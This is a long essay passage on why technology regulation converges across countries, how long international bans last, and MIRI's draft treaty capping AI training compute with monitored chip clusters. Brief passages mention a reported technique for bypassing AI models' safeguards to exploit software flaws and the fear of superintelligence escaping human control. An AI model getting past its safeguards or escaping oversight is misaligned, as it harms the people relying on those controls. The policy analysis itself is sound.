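None of these mechanisms fully explains a puzzle Robin Hanson raises in *The World Forager Elite* (2020): how regulation in one country can kill a technology when there are dozens of other independent countries. Competition should make the others more eager to try it. Yet he sees countries copying poor American rules on aircraft and the radio spectrum, and nearly all of them obstructing prediction markets.

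Hanson attributes the convergence to elites around the world, who talk to one another, form a consensus and press the authorities to follow it. A regulator whose policy fails will take far more blame if the policy was unusual than if other regulators had the same one. Hanson compares this to a band of foragers, who settled disputes by gossiping until they agreed, after which anyone who held out lost status. He rejects the explanation that regulators are simply adopting the best policy, because the common policies often look wrong to him and regulators sometimes change course together without strong new evidence.

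If he is right, policy should vary more over time than between countries, because countries change their policies together when the consensus changes. The economist John Cochrane found the idea plausible. In *Growth and regulation* (2020), he suggests that regulators want to be accepted by their peers, though he concedes that the damage done by regulation is very hard to measure.

A reader of Hanson's post offered a simpler explanation. Governments are blamed when they regulate too little and a catastrophe follows, but they face no comparable penalty for regulating too much. Every government would then drift towards strictness, even without a world elite. If regulators fear only the blame for accidents, one safe trial abroad might reassure them, but if they fear standing apart from other regulators, somebody prestigious has to move first.

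Hanson's most dramatic example is the pandemic. He says that in early 2020 elites talked, and most of the world suddenly adopted lockdowns and masks. But governments did have new evidence, since hospitals in northern Italy were running out of intensive-care beds in early March. Sweden also kept its restaurants and primary schools open. Another of his examples has weakened since court rulings in 2024 let Americans legally bet on elections through a regulated exchange.

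### Do American agencies govern the world?

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in effect regulates drugs for the whole world because other countries defer to it, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same for reactors. He argues that nobody could design a small modular reactor and just build it in Argentina, because people would not trust the Argentine regulators.

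He is partly right about drugs. Americans spend more on medicines than people in any other country, so companies design their trials to satisfy the FDA. Many smaller agencies also rely on its approvals. Other countries can still approve medicines without it. The FDA never authorised the Oxford–AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, but Britain did in December 2020, and well over a hundred countries went on to use it.

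Argentina is a poor example. Its own regulator authorised construction of CAREM25, a small Argentine-designed reactor, in September 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Argentina*. Workers poured the first concrete in February 2014, and Argentine firms were to make about 70 per cent of the components. The reactor remains unfinished, but the reported causes are late payments, design changes and budget cuts. A company with American backers now wants to build a larger modular reactor at the same site, and Argentina's regulator would again have to license it. Thiel might have a better case about exports, because foreign buyers could well prefer a design that a better-known regulator had approved.

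The wider record on nuclear power also counts against him. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that between the 1960s and the 2000s, construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In China, they had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed fairly stable. Chinese reactors typically take five or six years to build, about half as long as French and American ones. South Korea's costs fell by about 40 per cent between its first reactor and its most recent, according to AEI, an American think tank.

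The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that construction began on ten reactors in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. Over the past decade, 94 per cent of new projects used Chinese or Russian designs. China also already operates a small modular reactor on land. These facts would be hard to explain if Washington governed nuclear power everywhere.

Western countries slowed reactor construction at roughly the same time, partly because they all saw the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Their costs rose for different reasons. Liu and colleagues attribute the American increase to stricter regulation, a lack of standard designs, and rising prices for labour and materials. French costs soared around the 1980s, when France abandoned a proven American design for its own. France might have done better to keep copying, and Liu and colleagues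 recommend harmonized safety and licensing rules.

Thiel gave another explanation in an interview with The Harvard Salient, a student publication. He thinks nuclear power declined because India's 1974 test showed that civilian reactor technology could help to build bombs. Hanson also allows that the major powers may have pressed other countries to hold back. A shared interest in stopping the spread of weapons explains the limits on exports, but it explains less well why reactors became expensive in the United States and France, which already had the bomb.

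### Infecting volunteers

Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, can test a vaccine on far fewer people than an ordinary trial needs. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part in such trials for Covid. In September 2020, Hanson wrote that authorities everywhere had rejected the idea and would not allow even small experiments.

Britain soon departed from the consensus. The government announced funding in October 2020, an ethics committee approved a trial the following February, and researchers in London infected the first volunteers in March. They gave the virus to 36 healthy young adults, and about half of those in the final analysis caught it. None became seriously ill. Slovakia used rapid tests on most of its population in the autumn of 2020, although Hanson had also named cheap, less reliable tests among the rejected ideas.

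The British trial was designed to find how much virus was needed to cause an infection and how the infection developed. It did not test a vaccine, and it came too late to speed up the first ones. No country used a challenge trial to decide whether to authorise its first Covid vaccine, so Hanson's observation holds for the months when it mattered most.

Shared evidence can explain some of this caution. In 2020, doctors had no reliable cure for a volunteer who fell badly ill, and preparing a suitable strain of the virus took months. But some governments took different and arguably larger risks. Russia approved a vaccine in August 2020 before large-scale trials had shown that it worked, and China gave unproven vaccines to selected groups that summer. Deliberate infection seems to have carried a particular stigma, which fits Hanson's account of regulators who fear blame. One respected country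 took about a year to overcome that stigma.

### Supersonic aircraft

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and several European countries had similar bans. Hanson sees the world's aviation rules as copies of American ones, but governments had an obvious reason of their own to object, because an aircraft flying faster than sound produces a boom along its whole route. In 1964, the American government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise.

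At least one government did allow supersonic passenger flights over land. In 1977 and 1978, the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata, now Almaty in Kazakhstan. Even with permission to fly, the service lasted only about seven months because the aircraft was unreliable and costly to run.

Few countries are large enough to use a supersonic airliner only within their own borders. India refused to let Concorde fly over its territory at supersonic speed. In December 1977, the airlines had to suspend a new Concorde service to Singapore after three return flights because Malaysia objected to the noise. Countries adopted similar rules mainly because they shared an interest in quiet, and every country on a route had a veto.

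The American rule limited speed rather than noise, which is harder to defend, because an aircraft that made no audible boom on the ground would still have broken it. The ban had stood for more than fifty years when President Trump ordered the aviation regulator in 2025 to replace it with a noise standard. A noise limit from the start would have given designers a reason to build quieter aircraft.

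### Genetically modified crops

Rules on genetically modified (GM) crops never converged. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and GM varieties now cover more than 90 per cent of US maize, soya and cotton fields. The EU approved almost no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Its farmers now grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain, though they feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya. Regulators on both sides had access to the same studies, so evidence alone did not determine policy.

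Because of the split, seed companies could still turn to countries that allowed GM crops, and farmers in Argentina, Brazil and other countries also adopted them. But European buyers influenced what farmers elsewhere grew. In 2004, the American company Monsanto shelved a GM wheat it had already developed, because farmers in North America feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a famine in 2002, citing health worries and the risk to its exports.

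Argentina faced the same problem in 2020, when it approved a drought-tolerant GM wheat. It allowed commercial sales only if Brazil, its largest wheat customer, accepted the crop. Brazil approved flour made from the wheat in 2021, and Argentina gave full commercial approval in 2022. The developer needed permission from two governments, although it wanted to plant in only one country.

### Heritable gene editing

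National rules on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that descendants can inherit, match more closely than any others considered here. By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it.

A case in China tested this consensus. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Hanson says many people had expected China to defy the rest of the world on human cloning too, but it did not.

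Shared evidence explains much of the agreement. Editing an embryo can cause unintended genetic changes and can leave it with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Governments also have little to gain from allowing it, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened. A country that refused nuclear power, by contrast, might face an energy shortage. China tightened its law after an international outcry, so concern for its reputation probably played a part too.

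People can quickly use a gap in national rules, as happened with a related technique, mitochondrial replacement, which combines a couple's genetic material with a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases. Britain legalised it in 2015, while Congress stopped the FDA from considering it. A doctor from New York transferred an embryo in Mexico, which had no rule against it, and a healthy boy was born in 2016. The procedure needed only a clinic and a willing family, so one permissive country was enough.

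### The AI Act abroad

Governments talk about AI in similar terms. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) finds that 68 of 74 national strategies include ethical use among their principles. Their binding rules have much less in common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other places that regulate AI but have no developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

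Many Europeans had expected the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, to become a model for the world, as the EU's privacy law had. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, found few imitators. Peru passed similar laws, and Canada and Brazil drafted similar bills, but the Canadian one lapsed in January 2025. South Korea borrowed the EU's language about risk but not its heavy inspections before launch. The maximum Korean fine is about €21,000, while the EU can fine a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

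The EU then postponed part of its own law. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. The regulation also added new prohibitions, according to the law firm Cooley, so the EU did not simply retreat. The delay may discourage other countries from copying the law, but it cannot explain why so few had copied it before.

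The Act could still influence companies directly if they cannot treat Europe separately, but Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether they can. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra documents only in Europe, which costs little because building the model is the expensive part. The opposing view is that safety measures for the most advanced models apply to the model itself, so developers that accept the EU's code of practice will follow it worldwide. Bradford's condition that companies cannot separate markets would then hold for the safety measures but not for the paperwork.

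Companies' published documents provide some evidence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI companies still use the terms of the EU's privacy law, but that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly refers to the AI Act. This is a weak test, because companies don't normally describe their safety measures in privacy policies, and many of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect.

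### The June 2026 order

The United States affected foreign users much faster, without persuading any other country to change its laws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

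Officials were reportedly worried about a way of bypassing the models' safeguards to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology and had long advised companies that remote access to software was not an export.

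Foreign governments had little influence over the decision. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The EU had to negotiate with the White House. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

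According to an analysis for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order probably was not aimed at Europe, since Americans lost the models as well. This is a reasonable reading of the motive, but foreign users still depended on a company in the United States to run the models, so a user in Paris or Tokyo could not escape the order by appealing to French or Japanese law.

The order restricted access to two products for less than three weeks. It did not stop anyone abroad from building a similar model, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models remained available. The order may increase the number of independent developers. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes how French leaders called for more support for Mistral and politicians elsewhere in Europe renewed their demands for home-grown AI. Europe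 may not be able to build such models, even if its laws allow it.

### Where convergence leaves an exit

In most of these cases, states kept the legal power to set their own rules, but innovators lacked customers, suppliers or permission to cross a border. A large country that wants a technology for its own use has enough customers at home, and it can replace foreign suppliers over time. China started by importing reactors and based its own design on French technology, then learned to make complex components itself. But it began building reactors in large numbers only after American and European construction had been declining for about twenty-five years.

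Smaller countries do less to protect innovation when a technology needs a large market or expensive equipment. Argentina could license a reactor but struggled to pay for it, and it could not profitably grow a wheat variety that Brazil refused to buy. Smaller countries can matter a great deal when a technology is cheap and needs few customers, as Mexico did for mitochondrial replacement. Heritable gene editing comes closest to being blocked everywhere, but a single government could allow it by changing its law.

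Laws on advanced AI still differ widely, but companies in only two countries, the United States and China, build most of the leading models. If each country had a 50 per cent chance of blocking a line of research and decided independently, there would be a 25 per cent chance that both blocked it, compared with 0.1 per cent for the ten countries in the earlier table. If developers in both countries relied on the same chip factories, whoever controlled those factories could stop them all with one decision.

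## How long international bans on technologies last

How much a worldwide ban harms innovation depends largely on how long it lasts. In the earlier model of a closed world, the result depended on b, the rate at which such a world reopens, but the values of b were invented. Past bans provide some real evidence, although none bound every country and each covered only one field.

Several of the bans began as moratoriums, suspensions of a technology or line of research that supporters present as temporary. Others had no planned end. The table gives each ban's length from the date it took effect until it ended, or until December 2026 if it had not ended.

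| What it stopped | Who imposed it | Intended length | Actual length | How it ended, or where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant-DNA experiments | Scientists, voluntarily | Until a meeting in early 1975 | 7 months (1974–75) | Scientists replaced it with safety rules |
| Commercial whaling | International Whaling Commission | Review due by 1990 | About 41 years so far | In force, but does not bind Norway, Iceland or Japan |
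| Mining in Antarctica | Antarctic Treaty states | No end date | Almost 29 years so far | In force |
| Battleships above agreed limits | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | At least until the end of 1936 | 13 years (1923–36) | Ended after Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nationwide missile defences | United States, Soviet Union | Unlimited | Almost 30 years (1972–2002) | The United States withdrew |
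| All nuclear tests | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, informally | One year at first | Almost 3 years (1958–61) | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | More than 100 states, by a 1963 treaty | Unlimited | 63 years so far | In force, though France and China never joined |
| All nuclear test explosions | Most states, by a 1996 treaty | Unlimited | None | The treaty has never taken legal effect |
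| Field tests and sale of sterile-seed crops | Members of the UN biodiversity convention | Until science could justify them | 26 years so far | In place, but not strictly binding |
| Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Members of the UN biodiversity convention | Until science could justify it | 16 years so far | In place, but not strictly binding |
| Growing human embryos beyond 14 days | National laws and scientific guidelines | No end date | About 35 years so far in Britain | Still law in Britain; international guidelines dropped the fixed limit in 2021 |
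| Most use of LSD and similar drugs | Members of the 1971 psychotropics convention | No end date | 50 years so far | In force, but many countries license research |

The planned length of a ban did not reliably predict its actual length. The recombinant-DNA pause and the naval limits ended when the people who set them had said they might, but the whaling moratorium is still in force 36 years after it was due for review. Most arms-control and environmental treaties include no criteria for judging whether they have succeeded. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveyed a range of these treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole agreement would end.

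### A test for ossification

A rule ossifies when it outlasts the reason for it because it is too hard to change. A ban's long life does not prove ossification, since the reason for the ban may last just as long. The test starts with the reason countries gave when they adopted the ban, and whether it still holds. If it doesn't, the member countries may have found a new reason and be keeping the ban by choice. The ban has ossified only if they would drop or loosen it were that easier to do.

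### A pause that ended on time

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut up DNA from different species and join the pieces into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 a colleague warned him about putting such a hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

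Other laboratories were soon putting foreign genes into *E. coli*, and the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974, the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The committee also called for an international meeting early in 1975 to decide what to do next, so a review of the pause was planned from the start. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that many scientists were dismayed but that all complied.

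In February 1975, about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, California. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that on the last morning the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner asked for a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, which assigned levels of containment to types of experiment. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for the laboratories it supported.

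The scientists had not shown that the experiments were safe, and Fredrickson points out that the evidence would have to come from the experiments they had stopped. A ban on research can last indefinitely because it blocks the evidence that might justify lifting it. The Asilomar rules avoided this problem by letting most of the work go ahead under precautions.

These precautions lasted much longer than the pause. The NIH issued formal guidelines in July 1976 that still prohibited some experiments. It did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978. But the guidelines included a provision for changing them, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains, and the NIH amended them as evidence of safety accumulated. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant-DNA experiments were unregulated.

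The scientists who controlled the pause had a strong reason to end it because their own research was waiting, and critics saw this as a conflict of interest. The group Science for the People wrote to the conference that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely, and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. If the group had succeeded, the decision would have depended on people with less to gain from the research, and the pause would probably have lasted longer. Nobody could measure the risk in 1975, so the harmless outcome does not prove the critics were wrong to want more time.

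The pause did not ossify. It ended while the original reason, uncertainty about the hazards, still held.

### A temporary ban in its fifth decade

The whaling ban is the best-documented case of governments adopting a supposedly temporary ban and then failing to agree on how to end it. However, whaling is an old industry rather than a new technology, and banning it has probably prevented few inventions.

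In 1972, a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, which governments had created to manage whaling, had 14 members at the time and rejected the idea. By 1982 it had 37 members, who voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Scientists were too unsure how many whales were left to recommend safe limits. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* required members to assess the effects of the decision "by 1990 at the latest" and consider setting other limits.

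*The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita 2013) quotes negotiators to show that they intended the moratorium to be temporary. In 1981, for instance, the British delegation said it wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Joji Morishita has represented Japan at the International Whaling Commission and argues for whaling, but his quotations come from the Commission's meeting records, and the wording of the 1982 decision supports him. The British also wanted better killing methods, so the number of whales was never the only issue.

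The Commission's scientists then developed a cautious procedure for calculating catch limits. Members accepted it in 1994, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024), but have never used it. They wanted an inspection system first, and the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) noted that this and other steps were still outstanding. Their caution was reasonable, because Russian scientists had recently revealed that Soviet fleets had concealed the killing of well over 100,000 whales. But the talks on inspection continued until 2007, when the Commission recognised that it had reached an impasse.

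By then, a narrow majority had turned against the ban. Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that members voted 33 to 32 in 2006 that it was "no longer necessary". But changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes, or 49 on that turnout. A compromise proposed in 2010 would have allowed some whaling for ten years in exchange for smaller catches. It also failed, partly because campaigners and the Australian press treated it as the end of the moratorium, although Morishita argues that it would have saved whales.

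In 2018, Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission allow commercial catches from stocks its scientists considered healthy. Members rejected the proposal and reaffirmed the moratorium, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) describes. Japan left the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway was already hunting under a formal objection to the moratorium that it had lodged in 1982. Iceland had left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a similar objection.

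These exits allowed commercial whaling to continue, but they may also have helped the ban last. The governments that most disliked the ban could escape it without persuading anyone else to lift it, and Japan gave up its vote when it left. In 2024, members backed the moratorium by 37 to 12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Two years later, a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling was withdrawn on the last day of a meeting in Hobart, as *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) recounts. Iceland's government now plans to submit a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently. Reuters' *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026) notes that this would leave only Norway and Japan hunting whales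 commercially.

The original reason for the whaling moratorium no longer applies to some species. Morishita cites the Commission's own estimate of several hundred thousand minke whales in the Antarctic, though he accepts that blue whales there remain scarce. The moratorium came closest to ossification in 2006, when most of those voting wanted to end it but fell short of the three-quarters majority required. Its supporters have since regained a clear majority, and many of them would keep the ban even if whales were plentiful, because they object to killing them for profit.

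### Psychedelics and the lost decades

The Swiss chemist Albert Hofmann discovered the effects of LSD in 1943. By the mid-1960s, psychiatrists had given it to tens of thousands of patients, often as a treatment for alcoholism. Much of this research was poor by modern standards, but some was promising. In 2012, Teri Krebs and Pål-Ørjan Johansen pooled six randomised trials from the period and found that 59 per cent of patients treated with LSD had improved, compared with 38 per cent of control patients.

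As recreational use of psychedelics spread, governments restricted them at home and then by treaty. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances placed LSD, mescaline and psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms", in its strictest category, for drugs with a serious risk of abuse and little or no medical value. The convention lets governments authorise scientific use, and very limited medical use, in institutions they approve, but research on people almost stopped for about two decades. The British psychopharmacologist David Nutt has called this the worst censorship of science since the Catholic Church banned the works of Copernicus and Galileo.

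The convention caused only part of the decline. It took effect in August 1976, when the field had already been shrinking for a decade. A 1962 American law required drug companies to prove through controlled trials that their products worked, and such trials are hard to run when patients can easily tell whether they have taken LSD. The manufacturer, Sandoz, stopped supplying the drug in the mid-1960s, and the scandal around it deterred universities and funders. The convention probably did more to delay the field's recovery than to cause its collapse, because researchers now needed special licences and secure storage, and had to persuade officials to take a political risk.

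Individual governments reopened the field by making exceptions. Between 1988 and 1993, Switzerland, which did not join the convention until 1996, let a few psychiatrists treat patients with LSD or MDMA (ecstasy). In 1990, the American psychiatrist Rick Strassman began giving volunteers DMT, another drug in the strictest category, after a long effort to get federal permission. Researchers in Zurich studied psilocybin during the 1990s, and in 2006 a group at Johns Hopkins University published an experiment that attracted wide attention and new funding. Since July 2023, Australia has let approved psychiatrists prescribe psilocybin for some cases of depression and MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder.

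None of these governments had to amend the convention or wait for the others. As with mitochondrial replacement, one willing country was enough for trials to begin, and those trials could produce evidence for other countries. If one world regulator had issued every licence, an application refused in Washington could not have succeeded in Bern.

Part of the convention is outdated but hard to change. The risk of abuse is still some reason to restrict these drugs, but the assumption that they have little medical value has become much weaker, and LSD and psilocybin remain in the strictest category. Members can move a drug to a looser category if the World Health Organization assesses it and two-thirds of a UN commission agree, as they did in 1991 for THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis. But the case for moving a drug depends on clinical trials, which are harder to run when the drug is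 in the strictest category.

### The other bans

Antarctica's mining ban still serves its original purposes of protecting a fragile environment and avoiding quarrels over territory. From 2048, any member can demand a conference to review the ban, and many people mistake that date for its expiry. The reason for the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests also still holds, since explosions in the air would still spread fallout.

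The reason for the 1996 nuclear test ban remains, but the treaty has been too hard to bring into force, which is almost the opposite of ossification. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States, China and India, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, most nuclear powers have refrained from testing for decades.

The Washington Naval Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty each ended when one member withdrew. The naval treaty was meant to prevent an expensive arms race, and the danger of one had grown by 1936. Whether the missile treaty's original reason still held when it ended is more debatable. The treaty rested on the theory that defences would encourage each superpower to build more missiles. As Finke notes, George W. Bush argued that the Soviet collapse had changed the situation and that the treaty now prevented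 the United States from developing protection against terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia thought the original reason still held. Bush could withdraw without Russia's agreement, so the treaty had little chance to become entrenched.

In 2000, members of the biodiversity convention advised against field tests of sterile-seed crops, which are engineered so that farmers cannot grow a new crop from saved seed. Members worried that these crops would harm small farmers and affect neighbouring plants. The concern about farmers remains. The effect on neighbouring plants is difficult to determine without field tests, and some scientists think sterility could stop modified genes from spreading. No company has sold such seeds, so nobody can say with confidence whether the risk to neighbouring plants still justifies the moratorium.

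The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2010 decision on geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate, exempts small studies in controlled settings. Its stated reasons were inadequate science and the lack of effective international regulation. Both still apply, and the exemption lets researchers work on the science.

The 14-day limit on embryo research was a moral compromise. At about that age, an embryo can no longer split into twins and the first sign of a body plan appears. New evidence cannot refute a moral reason, but it can make the rule a greater obstacle to research. For decades the limit hindered scientists almost not at all, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016, two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days, then stopped to comply with the rule. Official advisers in the Netherlands and Britain's fertility regulator have since recommended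 a limit of 28 days. It is not clear that the rule has become too hard to change, though it might if legislators came to support a change and never found time to pass it.

### Why bans last

A ban tends to last when many parties must agree to lift it. All 26 states that were full decision-making members of the Antarctic Treaty in 1991 would have to ratify any change to its mining ban that came out of a review conference. If each state independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all 26 would agree would be about 6 per cent.

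Bans also last longer when there is little demand for what they prohibit, because member countries have little reason to fight for repeal and other countries have little reason to defy them. Mining in Antarctica would be extremely expensive, and seed companies have other ways to protect their products. Japanese people now eat only about one per cent as much whale meat as they did in the early 1960s.

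The 1963 test ban lasted because it let the nuclear powers keep testing weapons underground, which they went on to do more than a thousand times. Exceptions for licensed research have probably helped the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances last in a similar way, by giving its critics some of what they want without repeal.

Organisations that grow up around a ban can acquire an interest in keeping it. The body preparing for the 1996 nuclear test ban runs about 300 monitoring stations, although the treaty is not in force. Morishita describes the whaling moratorium as the foundation of the campaign against whaling, and campaigners helped to defeat the 2010 compromise. It is hard to tell how much such groups prolong a ban and how much they express support that would exist anyway. They do not always resist change. The NIH committee on recombinant DNA helped to loosen its own rules, but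 its members came largely from the field they regulated.

### Why bans break

Military value is the clearest reason that bans break down. Japan resented a naval treaty that allowed it only 60 per cent of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the United States, and left when it was preparing to expand. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and within two months exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. In both cases the other parties soon followed, because it is dangerous for a country to limit its weapons when its rivals do not. Japan's withdrawal from the whaling commission had no such effect, because its whaling did not threaten the security of other countries.

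Even while the naval limits were in force, they redirected innovation more than they stopped it. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and all the major navies put more effort into cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. During the Second World War, carriers replaced battleships as the most important warships.

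New evidence has done less to loosen bans. It led to looser rules on recombinant DNA within a few years because the committee in charge was looking for it and could act on it. The whaling commission received the scientific advice it had requested but did not change its catch limits. Evidence about psychedelics led officials in individual countries to grant exceptions allowed under the existing treaty.

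### What the sample leaves out

These examples are not a fair sample of all bans, because people remember the ones that lasted, failed dramatically or still cause arguments. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the ban in 1907 until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it still legally binds the few countries that ratified it. By 1911, an Italian pilot was dropping bombs on Libya. This forgotten ban would be the longest-lasting of all if measured by its time in legal force, though it stopped almost nothing.

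Other bans last because countries have little interest in what they prohibit. Since 1972, for example, a treaty has forbidden countries to place nuclear weapons on the seabed, which submarines had already made largely pointless. Bans would look very durable if the table included many such treaties, and fragile if it included every local or short-lived moratorium. It is also unknown how long the bans still in force will last.

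Subject to those warnings, the table gives a rough estimate of b. The eleven bans that took effect have lasted about 308 years in total, and four of them have ended. That is one ending for every 77 years, or a b of about 1.3 per century. But three of the four ended because a state with rivals wanted a weapon or a defence, which could not happen in a world without rival states. The fourth, the recombinant-DNA pause, ended because the people who had imposed it agreed to end it. Counting only that ending gives a b of about 0.3 per century, or an average length of about three centuries.

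The second estimate is based on a single seven-month pause among scientists, and it doesn't account for the exceptions that revived psychedelic research while the ban stayed in place. It may also be too pessimistic about a world government, which could perhaps repeal its own ban by an ordinary vote instead of persuading dozens of states to ratify the change. A treaty that bound every country would be hard to repeal, and there would be no rivals to break it.

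## Proposed global limits on AI development

None of the bans in the last section covered every country. Some AI researchers now want a limit on AI development that would apply everywhere. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could escape human control and cause human extinction.

These researchers see the exit option as the danger. Bayle's move to Rotterdam put nobody in Paris at risk, but a developer who built an uncontrollable superintelligence in a permissive country would threaten people everywhere. A limit that did not cover every country could therefore fail completely.

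### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published the most detailed proposal in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty and comment on each article.

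Developers train an AI model by repeatedly calculating adjustments to billions of internal numbers, called weights. The draft treaty limits how many arithmetic operations a training run may use. It also requires any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. The last column of the table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster allowed would take to reach each limit at half its theoretical speed.

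| Type of training | Limit (operations) | Rule above the limit | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring | About 2 weeks |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 | Banned | About 5 months |
| Any training run | 10^24 | Banned | About 4 years |

The cap on unmonitored chips would make it very slow to build a large new model in secret. It would do less to stop someone from illegally retraining an existing model, which could take only five months. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that would need further study.

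The top limit is low by recent standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so no developer could legally repeat either run. The treaty would therefore freeze general-purpose AI at roughly its current level, and people could keep using existing models. It would make exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

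The draft would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing power would fail without it. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and a task that needs 16 chips today would need less than one within three years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. A single discovery can also save years of work. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

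Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could use only methods on an approved list. This resembles the craft guilds that Mokyr criticised for making existing methods compulsory, although the guilds were protecting their incomes and this list is meant to prevent a catastrophe. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence to detect forbidden research. According to the draft's commentary, thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

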